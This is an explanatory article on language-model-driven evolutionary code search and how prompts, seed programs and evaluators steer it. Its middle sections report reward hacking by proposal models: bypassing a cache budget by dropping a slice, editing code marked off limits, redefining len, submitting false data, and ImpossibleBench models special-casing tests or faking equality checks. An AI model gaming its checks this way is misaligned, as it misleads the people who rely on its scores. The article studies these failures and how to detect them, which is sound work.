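Code in the prompt worked better for the first of these methods. In an earlier version of the study, when the researchers gave it a function that computes the largest possible radii for given centres, it matched ShinkaEvolve's best result within 1,000 samples. The function solves part of the problem exactly, whereas a model given a hint about corners still has to write the code.

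These effects can be compared with the effect of changing the evaluator, which Gideoni and colleagues also tested. They used the uncertainty inequality, a problem from Fourier analysis where lower values are better and the record before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523. With the usual formulation, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then changed the evaluator so that the search covered a larger class of functions and ran into fewer numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and the two simple methods all found 0.3482, an improvement on the old record about 20 times as large as the one from the usual formulation. The identical results under the old evaluator suggest that 0.3521 was already close to the best value it allowed. If so, no change of wording could have produced the larger improvement without changing the evaluator.

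None of these experiments gave the model a false or irrelevant description, though ShinkaEvolve's hints come closest to an unsuitable text. The experiments therefore don't show how quickly the scores and parent programs would offset the effect of such a description. Another limitation is that the newest model in any of the prompt comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is older than the models Google's AlphaEvolve service now uses.

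*Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), on the use of such systems in computer systems research, gives advice that fits these mixed results. It recommends a specific, structured problem statement in every case, because many programs fail due to missing context, such as undocumented functions. It is more cautious about hints, which can prevent wasted attempts and are especially useful when a search is stuck, but can also limit the model to small adjustments of a known solution.

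### The seed program also sets limits

The same work warns that the seed program strongly shapes the search. A seed close to the best known solution can confine the search to small refinements. A very poor seed can leave the search with too little direction, and a clear purpose text may not be enough to make up for it.

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. A language model stores intermediate results for every token of its prompt in a key-value cache, which can use a lot of memory. Their system, CacheCraft, uses OpenEvolve to search for rules for which tokens' results to discard. The evaluator measures how well a model answers questions about long texts after the cache has shrunk. In the first stage of the evaluation cascade, a candidate must score at least 45 points on a small sample of questions.

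In one experiment, the seed was a published rule that ranks tokens only by the size of their stored keys. After 500 iterations, no candidate had passed the first stage, and the best had scored 6.2. CacheCraft's prompts state the objective, but the search still did not reach a working rule from this seed. Poudel and colleagues conclude that small code edits can't bridge such a large structural gap in this setting.

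The evaluation cascade probably made the problem worse. In CacheCraft, only candidates that pass the later stages enter the program database. A program that raised the score from 3 to 6 would have been progress, but it could not have become a parent, so the model would have kept editing the same seed. A lower threshold, or a score that rewarded partial progress, might have allowed the search to improve on the seed.

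A search that starts from a distant seed can sometimes get close to the best known rule. A longer run of 1,500 iterations began with a rule that combined five measures, none of which appears in CacheCraft's best rule. By iteration 1,073, the run's best program used the same three measures as CacheCraft's rule and scored within about half a point of it. A program that exploited the evaluator later replaced it. With only one run from each seed, it is impossible to tell whether the richer seed, the extra iterations or luck made the difference.

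The search that produced the best rule started much closer to the goal. Poudel and colleagues built its seed from the research literature and the failures of their earlier runs, and the seed scored about 91.2 before evolution began. Over the next 25 iterations, the search adjusted two of the seed's three weights and raised the score by about 0.2 points.

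## Which one wins when the text and the evaluator disagree?

In the experiments on wording, the text and the evaluator specified the same goal. Several teams have also reported searches in which the task would have been clear to a reader, but the highest-scoring program avoided it. These conflicts arose because the user had accidentally left an obvious requirement out of the scoring code, so a program could score well without meeting it.

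### A compression rule that kept everything

Poudel and colleagues documented two such cases in CacheCraft, their system for finding rules that shrink a language model's key-value cache. Each candidate has two functions. `score_tokens` rates how much each prompt token matters, and `select_tokens_to_keep` returns the positions of the tokens whose stored results should stay in memory. The cache budget is the number of tokens to keep, which is about 490 for a 4,096-token prompt at 88% compression.

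The text made the purpose clear. The prompt stated the objective, the second function's name described its job, and its code read the budget from a variable called `cache_budget`. But the evaluator only measured how well a model answered questions about long texts after the candidate had selected what to keep in the cache. It did not check whether the candidate had kept to the budget. Since a model generally answers better with more of its cache, the best strategy under this evaluator was to discard nothing.

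Two of four searches, each 500 iterations long, arrived at that strategy. The selection function originally ended with this line:

`return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

`argpartition` reorders the positions so that the k highest-scoring tokens come last, and the slice `[-k:]` keeps only those k. In both searches, the proposal model removed the slice. The function then returned every position, so the surrounding code kept the whole cache.

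Poudel and colleagues noticed the problem because the scores were too good. Both programs scored 95.6 on the full benchmark at 88% compression, while the model with its cache intact scored 95.7. The researchers checked which tokens the programs kept, found that none had been dropped, and traced this to the missing slice. After they restored it, one program scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, compared with 84.6 for CacheCraft's best rule. They also changed the evaluator to reject any candidate of this type that doesn't keep exactly the budgeted number of tokens.

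The proposal model may not have been trying to cheat, since losing five characters from the end of a line is an ordinary programming slip. Most slips lower the score and disappear, but this one produced the best score in the run.

### An edit outside the editable block

Poudel and colleagues later wrote a new seed program with the selection function outside the editable block. They noted this in a comment and wrote in a docstring that the block markers protected the scoring logic.

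They used this seed for the 1,500-iteration run. At iteration 1,073, that run had a program within about half a point of CacheCraft's best rule, with scores of 90.51 in the first stage of the evaluation cascade and 90.70 in the second. By iteration 1,264, another program had replaced it with scores of 96.06 and 95.61, again about what the model achieves without compression. This program was also missing the slice, this time from the function the seed described as off limits.

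The markers didn't restrict edits because OpenEvolve, the search engine underneath CacheCraft, didn't enforce them. Its default prompt asked the model to suggest improvements and showed the format for edits, but it never mentioned the markers. The code that applied the edits didn't check whether they fell inside an editable block. However, another appendix in the paper describes a prompt that does ask for changes to the editable region. If the run used that prompt, the model didn't follow the instruction, but OpenEvolve accepted the edit in either case.

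The same run had altered fixed code once before, when an edit on one island cut a data structure from 22 fields to 5. The good program from iteration 1,073 came from a different line of descent, in which the fixed code had survived by luck.

Poudel and colleagues propose a repair in three parts:

- About ten lines of new code would make OpenEvolve reject an edit if the passage it replaces lies outside every editable block.
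- One added sentence in the prompt would explain the markers and warn that the system discards edits outside them.
- The evaluator would check for outputs of the wrong length and for outputs that keep everything.

The third part alone would have caught this exploit, so the run presumably used an evaluator without the length check. Only the second part is text, and it describes to the model a rule that the first part enforces.

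The researchers also recommend a proposal model that reasons before it answers, because they expect such a model to stay within a boundary even when no code enforces it. Their long run couldn't test this expectation because it used a Qwen3.5 model of about 35 billion parameters with reasoning switched off.

### Missing experts and a false length

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of *Barbarians at the Gate*, describes a similar failure in load balancing. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Some experts are much busier than others. The evolved algorithm sets the number of copies of each expert and assigns each copy to a GPU, so that the GPUs share the work evenly.

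The evaluator simulated the GPUs and measured the algorithm's speed and its balance factor, which is the average load per GPU divided by the highest load on any GPU. The combined score gave the two equal weight.

*SeaEvo* (2026), a separate study of the same task, prints a prompt that requests better load balancing and a faster algorithm, and that lets the algorithm replicate some experts. Cheng and colleagues may have worded their prompt differently, but anyone reading such a prompt would assume that all the experts have to remain available, because a model can't send tokens to an expert that no GPU holds.

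One candidate achieved a high balance score by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. In a layer with 256 experts, that would leave only about eight to distribute. Cheng and colleagues then changed the evaluator to require at least one replica of every expert. In discussing the exploit, they don't say how they discovered it. A later benchmark version of the task, described in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), lists the replica rule among its constraints and gives a score of zero to any submission that edits code outside the permitted lines.

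One of the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues reported a stranger exploit, in which the system had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length." Python lets a program define its own kind of list and choose what the built-in function `len` returns for it. `len` could then return 1,000 for a list of ten points, and an evaluator that measured a construction with `len` would accept that number.

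AlphaEvolve can't edit its evaluator, but in this exploit one of the evaluator's calls ran code that the candidate had supplied. The published remark doesn't include the problem statement or the repair. One possible repair is for the evaluator to go through the list and count the items itself. Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacks a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments, and their users found that closing the loopholes took a lot of effort.

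Evolutionary search found exploits in evaluators long before language models wrote the changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects anecdotes from that period. Much of that work relied on random changes, so a search can find an exploit without understanding the task or the evaluator.

### How selection spreads an exploit

An exploit needs to appear only once to affect the rest of a search. Oved and colleagues measured how far an exploit can spread in a task where programs schedule 300 database transactions to finish sooner. The best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of the transactions. In the worst run, which lasted only 200 iterations, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all contained the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

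Most children of a high-scoring exploit inherit the fault, because the proposal model edits existing code. Suppose one child corrects the fault and schedules the other 297 transactions. It now does the job, but it loses most of its parent's score, so it will rarely be selected as a parent itself.

This effect could be strong in Vesper, an evolutionary system in which coding agents write and test the candidates (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*). Vesper draws 70% of its parents from the top fifth of programs by score, and each island holds at most five programs. If the rule applies within each island, the top fifth is a single program, so an exploit ranked first would be the parent 70% of the time.

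Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square, where the best known sum of radii is about 2.636. In some runs, a second agent inspected each candidate and removed exploits before they could be used as parents. Without this inspection, the best reported scores in runs with the stronger of two models were above ten billion.

Good programs still survived in those runs. After the researchers excluded every score above 3, the best remaining program reached 2.63599. Excluding those scores can't remove a valid packing, because the circles' total area is at most 1, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. However, the cutoff would have missed an exploit that scored 2.64.

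The scores that Ishibashi and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that inspection improved the stronger model's results. In one comparison, the best valid score was 2.63599 both with and without inspection. In the other, it was 2.63110 with inspection and 2.63599 without. Perhaps the remaining 30% of parent draws, which come from lower-scoring programs, kept enough of the search on the real problem.

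Other searches recovered less well. Oved and colleagues had to drop three transaction-scheduling runs from their audited comparison because all the top programs in each archive used the exploit.

Rerunning a suspicious program doesn't always reveal an exploit. Another of Oved and colleagues' tasks was to plan cheap data transfers between cloud regions. The simulator calculated the cost from network data that the candidate submitted with its plan, so a candidate could submit false data and reduce the calculated cost to a fraction of the true one. A second run gave the same false cost. The researchers caught the exploit only by comparing the submitted network with the original.

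This can also happen when the evaluator is a model rather than ordinary code. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, in which a second model scored the answers. Some prompts were so unusual that they confused the second model as well, and it began to label safe answers as unsafe. The search then favoured those prompts until the researchers replaced the scores with comparisons between answers.

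### Would a model that knows the purpose leave the gap alone?

One could object that these searches asked too little of the proposal model, since a capable model that understands the purpose and is clearly told not to exploit the evaluator might decline to do so. Cheng and colleagues offer some support. They recommend a structured prompt that sets out the problem, the evaluation criteria and the context, and say that in their experience polishing it before a search has been crucial to preventing exploits. They don't give exploit rates with and without such a prompt.

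Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured the effect of wording directly, although not in an evolutionary search. They took programming tasks with automatic tests and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different outputs for the same input, such as both 4 and 5 for `f(2)`. A program can pass only by cheating, so the share of tasks that a model passes is its cheating rate. Models could read the tests and submit up to ten attempts.

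The researchers compared four prompts. All of them ordered the model, in capital letters, not to modify the tests, so the experiment didn't test the model without that prohibition. The loosest prompt also asked the model to pass all tests, and the second dropped that request. The third told the model to point out flawed tests and said that a correct program mattered more than passing them. The strictest told it to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape its code to pass.

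On tasks that required a single function, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with either of the two looser prompts. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The prompt's wording made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original, solvable tasks.

The effect was much smaller on tasks that required changes to a large codebase, as the table shows. Zhong and colleagues also gave models a phrase they could submit to end the task and call for a human. This worked well for the two OpenAI models but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1.

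| Type of task | Change to the instructions | Model | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single function | Strictest prompt instead of a looser one | GPT-5 | Over 85% | 1% |
| | | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Large codebase | Strict prompt instead of a looser one | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| | | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Large codebase | Option to call for a human | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
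| | | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The results show that wording can reduce exploits, but also that a model can obey one prohibition and cheat in another way. Some models left the tests alone and wrote a class whose equality check always returned true, much like the list with a false length. Others wrote code that checked for particular test inputs and returned the expected answers.

These tests used single coding agents, so they are only indirect evidence about evolutionary search. Some differences suggest that a search would produce fewer exploits. There are usually honest ways to improve the score in an evolutionary search, but none in ImpossibleBench. The models in ImpossibleBench could also see the tests, while FunSearch removes the evaluator from the prompt. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but performance on the solvable tasks also fell.

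A search, however, asks for hundreds or thousands of proposals and keeps the one that scores highest, so even an exploit that the model rarely writes can win. GPT-5's 1% doesn't translate directly into a rate per proposal, because the model cheated on about one task in a hundred and might never cheat on the others, however often it tried them.

The strictest prompt and the call for a human also work only if somebody receives the model's objection. In the standard evolutionary loop, when the model refuses to write code, the system gets no candidate and asks again. A model could refuse 99 times and exploit the gap once, and the database would contain only the exploit. The search would need a separate channel for the model to report a faulty evaluator.

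Vesper reports exploit rates during an evolutionary search. With the inspecting agent switched on, it flagged 7.8% of candidates from the stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, in one setup and 16.6% in another, where agents could also consult a record of earlier attempts. It flagged none from the weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits.

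That conclusion rests on one task, two runs per setup, and an inspector that used the weaker model. The inspector might have overlooked exploits written by the same model. But regardless of the inspection, none of the weaker model's reported scores was impossible, so the difference on this task is probably real.

It is less clear whether this extends to other models. Zhong and colleagues also found that more capable models generally cheated more on the large-codebase tasks, yet Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such comparisons, because the models also differ in training and prompting. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring 0.6% of the time, while a version with further reinforcement learning did so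 13.9% of the time. The behaviour of newer proposal models may therefore depend as much on their training as on their capability.

Even a model that always followed its instructions could produce an exploit by accident, for example by dropping a slice, and telling it not to cheat wouldn't prevent that. A more specific instruction, such as "return exactly as many tokens as the budget allows", might make the mistake rarer. But a user who can state the requirement that precisely can usually also check it with a line of code, and the check works whether or not the exploit is deliberate.

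### Exploits that nobody reports

In the CacheCraft and load-balancing cases, a clearer statement of the purpose would have told a human reader almost nothing new. The evaluator's scores still determined the ranking, and reversing it required a change to the code. If reported exploits were a fair sample of all conflicts between text and evaluator, the evaluator would seem to win nearly every time.

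The reported cases are not a fair sample. Researchers caught CacheCraft's exploits because the scores matched those of an uncompressed model, and a sum of radii above ten billion was obviously wrong. An exploit that raised a score by 2% would look like ordinary progress, and its discoverers might publish it as an improvement. The record also leaves out cases where a proposal model understands the purpose and never uses a gap in the evaluator, because there is no incident to report.

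Oved and colleagues' audit avoids part of this bias because they checked winning programs systematically instead of waiting for a suspicious score. Exploits had inflated the results for 3 of their 15 combinations of task and search method. On another task, an exploit would have won under all three methods without the existing check for incomplete work, bringing the total to 6 of 15. These figures come from five tasks and one proposal model, and include only the kinds of exploit the researchers knew how to detect.

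## Can a program earn its top score fairly and still miss the purpose?

A program can pass an audit for exploits and still disappoint its user, because the evaluator measured something narrower than the user wanted. The evaluator may have tested the program on too few cases, or on cases unlike those it will meet in use. Its scores may be noisy, so that a lucky program beats a better one. Or the user may want a quality that the evaluator doesn't score, such as readability or a low running cost.

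### Bin packing without small items

FunSearch's online bin packing results from 2023 are a well-studied case of unrepresentative tests. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved one heuristic, or rule of thumb, on 20 instances of 120 items each, with item sizes from 20 to 100 and bins that held 150. They then tested it on four public datasets, OR1 to OR4, which contain increasing numbers of items. The main baseline was best fit, a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. On OR1, best fit used 5.81% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, and FunSearch's heuristic used 5.30% more. On OR4, best fit used 4.94% more bins than the bound, and the heuristic used 2.47% more.

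The researchers evolved a second heuristic on five instances whose item sizes followed a Weibull distribution, as job sizes roughly do in many real scheduling problems. On instances with 100,000 items, its excess was 0.03%, compared with 3.79% for best fit.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that the first heuristic generalizes, since its training instances were all the size of OR1 and it did even better on larger ones. But the larger instances drew their item sizes from the same range as the training instances, so the test showed only that the heuristic could handle more items.

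In a broader test, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, compared five heuristics written by language models with five designed by people, using 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall, using an average of 5.85% more bins than the lower bound. FunSearch's Weibull heuristic came last, with an average excess of 113.21%. The heuristic from the OR experiment came second, although it was not the sole winner on any dataset.

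Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out why these heuristics succeed on the kinds of instances they were developed for. The OR heuristic puts an item in a bin if this leaves at most 7 units of space. Otherwise, it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. It therefore never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units, which would almost always be wasted because no item is smaller than 20. Keeping bins open for a tighter fit helps only if enough items are still to come. With fewer than 90 items, best fit did better on average.

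Now suppose every item has size 10. The heuristic puts 12 items in a bin, which leaves 30 units. A thirteenth item would leave 20, so the heuristic opens a new bin. Best fit packs 15 items into each bin, so the heuristic uses 25% more bins. No training instance contained such small items, so the evaluator never penalized this behaviour.

Later work has continued to test on the same distributions, which can't show how a heuristic performs when the distribution of item sizes changes. *GigaEvo* (2025) reports a new record on Weibull instances, lowering the excess from FunSearch's 0.68% to 0.55%. *HiFo-Prompt* (2025) varies the bin capacity and the number of items, with five Weibull instances per setting, and calls its heuristics robust. *X-evolve* (2025) points out that bin packing, unlike the cap set problem, calls for a policy that generalizes, but it evaluates its own policy on the OR datasets.

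### Held-out tests

A held-out test uses instances that play no part in selection, so the search can't fit the program to them. The results show how much of an improvement carries over to new cases. The instances also have to resemble the intended use. OR2 to OR4 were held out from FunSearch's search, but they were too similar to the training instances to reveal the weakness with small items.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines this on problems from AtCoder programming contests. Four systems searched for programs using public test scores, and the researchers later rescored the best programs on the contests' private tests. Two of the systems overfit on at least 30% of the problems they were checked on, so their public gains did not carry over. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests,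 while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

An obvious remedy is to test each candidate on more instances during the search, but the same budget then covers fewer candidates. *AdaEva* (2026) compared ways of dividing an evaluation budget across 14 combinations of search system, benchmark and model. On held-out instances from a different distribution, no fixed number of instances per candidate was competitive in all 14 combinations. A method that adjusted the number during the search ranked at or near the top in every one.

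A held-out test becomes less informative each time somebody acts on its result. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes a strict setup for evolving GPU programs, in which one hardware-workload configuration stays hidden and is used only once, after the search has ended. If a user instead runs 20 searches, checks each winner on the held-out set and keeps the best, the winning result is partly luck. The language model never sees the set, but the user has still used it to select a program. The same problem arises when a user keeps revising the evaluator until the held-out result improves, or when many papers compete on one benchmark.

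### Scores that reward luck

Some evaluators give the same program a different score each time, for example because they train a model from random starting values. Write a program's score as

s = q + ε,

where q is its true quality and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of σ. Noise averages out to zero over all programs, but not for the winner, because a high ε helps a program win. If 100 equally good programs compete and the noise is normally distributed, the winner's score will on average be about 2.5σ too high. With 2,500 programs, the excess is about 3.5σ. Averaging k independent evaluations divides σ by √k, so halving the noise takes four times as much computing.

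Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random choices, makes a score repeatable, but the search can then favour programs that happen to suit that seed.

Gideoni and colleagues found this kind of luck in searches for agent scaffolds, which are programs that combine several calls to a language model to solve a problem. The scaffolds answered questions from a mathematics competition, and each accuracy figure came from three passes over the questions. Every automated search picked a scaffold that did worse on the test questions than a simple majority vote among several answers. When the researchers evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three, the scaffolds' scores fell even on the original validation questions, and the apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling disappeared.

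Language models used as graders can be even noisier. In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025), one model's repeated scores for the same program covered the entire possible range. Giving these scores a large weight let programs with lucky scores disrupt the search, while a small weight failed to filter out pathological programs.

### Designing a probe for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) encountered both noise and a narrow score when they used AlphaEvolve to help detect requests for cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they wanted a better activation probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a prompt. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe needs far fewer computing resources than having a second language model check each prompt. But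 probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones, and training on long prompts took 22 times the computing resources.

The seed program was a simple attention probe, which calculates a weighted average over all the tokens in a prompt. In a long prompt, a short harmful passage can have little effect on that average. The evaluator trained each candidate design on short prompts and measured its errors on validation data that included long ones. The score to minimize was the largest of several weighted error rates. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 200 and missed attacks a weight of 4, so a false-alarm rate of 1% counted as much as missing half of all attacks.

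A single run tested about 2,500 designs and, by its own measure of test error, closed about half the gap between the seed and a perfect probe. An early design replaced the average with the highest-scoring tokens, an idea the researchers had also developed by hand. The final design added gates and several penalty terms.

The gain on test data was smaller than it appeared on the search curve. Under an error weighting the project adopted later, the test error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, a 28% reduction. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early drop in the search curve came from luck, since some random seeds produce probes that happen to suit the metric. To reduce this noise, they had the evaluator train each design with several seeds. They also simulated a simplified AlphaEvolve run to judge whether reducing the noise further would justify the extra computation.

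The separate error rates show what the search did and didn't improve.

| Test error | Part of the search score? | Seed probe | Final evolved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Yes | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | Yes | 9.98% | 9.74% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | Yes | 87.88% | 4.76% |
| False alarms, long prompts | Accounts in the paper differ | 0.0% | 1.72% |
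| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | No | 2.40% | 11.28% |
| Missed attacks, automated red teaming | No | 43.39% | 27.61% |

The largest improvement was on attacks in long prompts. If the validation errors resembled these test errors, this was by far the seed's worst weighted error, so reducing it was the only way to improve the score at first. The score did not include known jailbreaks, which are published tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The final design missed more of them than the seed did, and the early design missed 42.28%. The search also left out the red-teaming attacks, in which a language model had disguised harmful requests as stories, but the evolved probe did better on them. Selection doesn't protect a quality that is left out of the score, though that quality won't necessarily get worse.

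The evolved probe was statistically better than the seed overall, but no better than the best probes Kramár and colleagues had designed themselves. They used one of their own in further experiments. The search score also used some long-prompt data that the rest of the project reserved for testing, so the held-out data were not completely separate. They retrained the designs on the final training data and found that the designs also worked well with another model and other datasets, which suggests that the overlap did not matter much.

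In the same project, AlphaEvolve also produced an unintended exploit while improving a prompt for generating jailbreaks. The evaluator counted a missing response from the target model as a success, so some early runs ended up crashing the servers with very long jailbreaks. The researchers changed the evaluator to count a missing response as a failure, and they report that surprises of this kind were common.

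Kramár and colleagues recommend systems like AlphaEvolve for safety problems that a user can express as optimizing one or a few numbers. They warn that building a good evaluator takes a lot of work. They usually started with a small run, compared its winner on metrics outside the score, found out why those metrics lagged, and only then started a larger run. This is a sensible way to discover missing requirements, but it uses the extra metrics to redesign the search, so a final check needs data not used in the redesign.

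### Qualities without a score

Nothing keeps programs simple during a search unless simplicity affects selection. In the mathematical runs that Pelleriti and colleagues analysed, the best program was typically a third longer than the seed and had 70% more numerical constants. The contest programs, which started from long seeds, hardly grew.

FunSearch favours shorter programs, but a short program can be hard to understand. FunSearch's Weibull heuristic has a few lines, one of which takes each bin's score and subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. Herrmann and Pallez could not explain the heuristic's success from the code and had to run experiments on it, as they would with a black box. They found that it mostly avoids leaving gaps of less than about 20 units, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code.

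Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable thresholds, one for a tight fit and one for the smallest gap worth leaving. With thresholds chosen for each distribution, the rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's OR heuristic and 0.12% fewer than its Weibull heuristic. Choosing the thresholds took minutes on a laptop. They acknowledge that knowing a rule better than best fit existed may have helped them.

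Running time can also go unscored. If an evaluator's only check on speed is to reject programs that take more than ten seconds, a nine-second program gets the same score as an equally accurate one-second program. The user can add running time or program length to the score, but then has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a faster or shorter program. Readability is harder to measure, and may need a human reader or a language-model grader.

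### Can a fuller purpose text close the gap?

A user could tell the proposal model that a bin packing heuristic must work for items of any size. The model might then propose more general rules, but the specialized rule would probably still score highest on the original 20 instances. The OR1 results suggest that the specialized rule would beat best fit by about half a percentage point.

Adding one instance could reverse that order. Suppose the score is the average percentage of excess bins, and the user adds an instance with 120 items of size 10. The specialized rule needs ten bins for it, while best fit, the more general rule, needs only the minimum of eight. If the other 20 instances resemble OR1, the specialized rule's average excess rises to about 6.2%, and best fit's falls to about 5.5%.

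A fuller purpose description can help when the program the user wants would also score well. Herrmann and Pallez's simpler rule beat FunSearch's heuristics on the distributions used to evolve them, so a prompt that led the model to propose that rule could have produced a clearer winner with the same evaluator. However, thresholds that suit one distribution may not suit another. FunSearch's skeleton gives the heuristic only the current item and the space left in each bin, so even a well-instructed model has no direct way to make the rule adapt to the sizes of later items.

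Extra information can also lead the search to fit its programs to the test cases. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) compared searches with and without access to the evaluator's source code on a signal-processing task. The code showed how the task and scoring rule worked, but it also showed the fixed test cases. Access raised the average score by 0.093 on those cases, but by only 0.009 on new signals with different statistical properties. Two of the search methods did slightly worse on the new signals when they had access. On circle packing, where the evaluator scores the one arrangement the user wants, access changed the score by less than 1%. Cheng and colleagues recommend diverse test sets, and feedback detailed enough to guide the model without encouraging it to fit particular cases.

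The prompt text can visibly affect qualities that the evaluator ignores. Late in the Gemini probe search, the best programs began to contain comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". Kramár and colleagues think the likely cause was one of their prompts, which asked the model for a "crazy idea" that nobody else would think of. The comments made the programs harder to understand but did not affect their scores, so selection did not favor programs without them.

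## How does an evaluator check that a candidate is correct?

An evaluator usually tests whether a candidate's output is valid and measures how good it is. CacheCraft's evaluator measured quality but didn't test the cache budget, so a program that ignored the budget could win. Validity tests range from a few lines of code that inspect the output to a computer-checked formal proof. Stronger tests generally take longer to write or run, so some users apply a weak test to every candidate and a strong one to the winner.

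### Invalid and low-scoring candidates

The simplest test is an output contract, a list of conditions that the output must meet before it receives any score. The evaluator in Google's circle-packing tutorial has one, and Georgiev and colleagues used the same kind for the problem of placing a fixed number of squares inside a unit square so that their total side length is as large as possible.

A valid arrangement of tiny squares gets a low score, but it can still enter the database, become a parent and lead to a better arrangement. An invalid arrangement should never outrank a valid one. Returning zero for every failure can break this rule. For example, an evaluator that rewards speed might return the negative of the running time. A working program that takes two seconds would then score −2 and rank below a program that crashes and gets zero.

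Rejecting all invalid output also keeps selection from favouring near misses, as in the problem of touching cylinders. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes had the evaluator repair the output instead. In a problem about polynomials whose roots must lie inside a disc, the evaluator moved any root that fell outside to the disc's edge before scoring.

They also used penalties. One task was to find a large set A of whole numbers up to N such that, for every a and b in A, ab + 1 is divisible by a square number greater than 1. The score was |A|/N minus the number of pairs that broke this rule. Because |A|/N is at most 1, a set with even one such pair scores zero or below, so every positive score belongs to a valid set. An invalid set with few such pairs still ranks above one with many.

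An evaluator can penalize some violations more heavily than others. In a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the tiles had to leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and column of a grid. The evaluator gave an infinite penalty for overlapping tiles but a finite one for rows and columns with the wrong number of uncovered squares, so the search could reduce these errors gradually.

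### Four engineering projects at Google

Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on four parts of Google's computing infrastructure. In the first two projects in the table, the surrounding code made every candidate's output acceptable. In the other two, a candidate could change what the code computed, so the team needed separate checks.

| Project | What AlphaEvolve could change | How the team ensured correctness | Reported gain |
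|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | The ranking of suitable machines | By construction | 0.7% of fleet-wide computing resources recovered |
| Matrix multiplication kernel | How to divide the work into tiles | By construction | 23% average speedup |
| Attention code | Code generated by a compiler | Random inputs, then experts for all inputs | 32% speedup of the attention kernel |
| Arithmetic circuit | The circuit's description | Verification methods and the chip's designers | Unnecessary bits removed, no percentage given |

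The scheduling project involved Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, no new job can use those processors. The evolved function ranks machines by how evenly a job would use what they have left. If the job would take a share c of a machine's free processing capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's priority is

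−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ. If the job takes half of each resource on a machine, that machine scores −3. If it takes 20% of the processing capacity and 80% of the memory, the score is −5.25, so Borg will tend to avoid such a machine.

Borg uses the function only to rank machines it has already found to be available and able to run the job. Even a random ranking would produce a permissible assignment, so Novikov and colleagues call the decisions effectively correct by construction. A permissible assignment can still waste resources, so the team scored candidates in a simulator and tested the winner on held-out workloads before deploying it. Measurements across the fleet then confirmed the simulator's results.

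The second project sped up a kernel (a low-level program for an accelerator chip) that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. The kernel splits each multiplication into smaller blocks called tiles. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the tile sizes and did not change the mathematical operation. The evaluator timed each rule on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. The speedup in the table is relative to a rule designed by experts. The faster kernel shortened Gemini's training time by 1%.

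For the third project, AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had generated for attention, the core computation of a transformer language model. A bad edit could change the result, so the team ran each candidate and the original code on random inputs and compared the outputs. This kind of test finds common faults but often misses rare ones. If a fault affects a fraction f of inputs, the chance that n independent random inputs all miss it is (1 − f)^n. With 1,000 inputs, the test almost always catches a fault that affects 1% of inputs. It has a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects 0.1% of inputs, and a 99.9% chance of missing one that affects one input in a million.

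Selection can make this problem worse, because a program that skips the handling of a rare case may run faster and be selected. In the attention project, human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Reviewing every candidate this way would have been far too slow.

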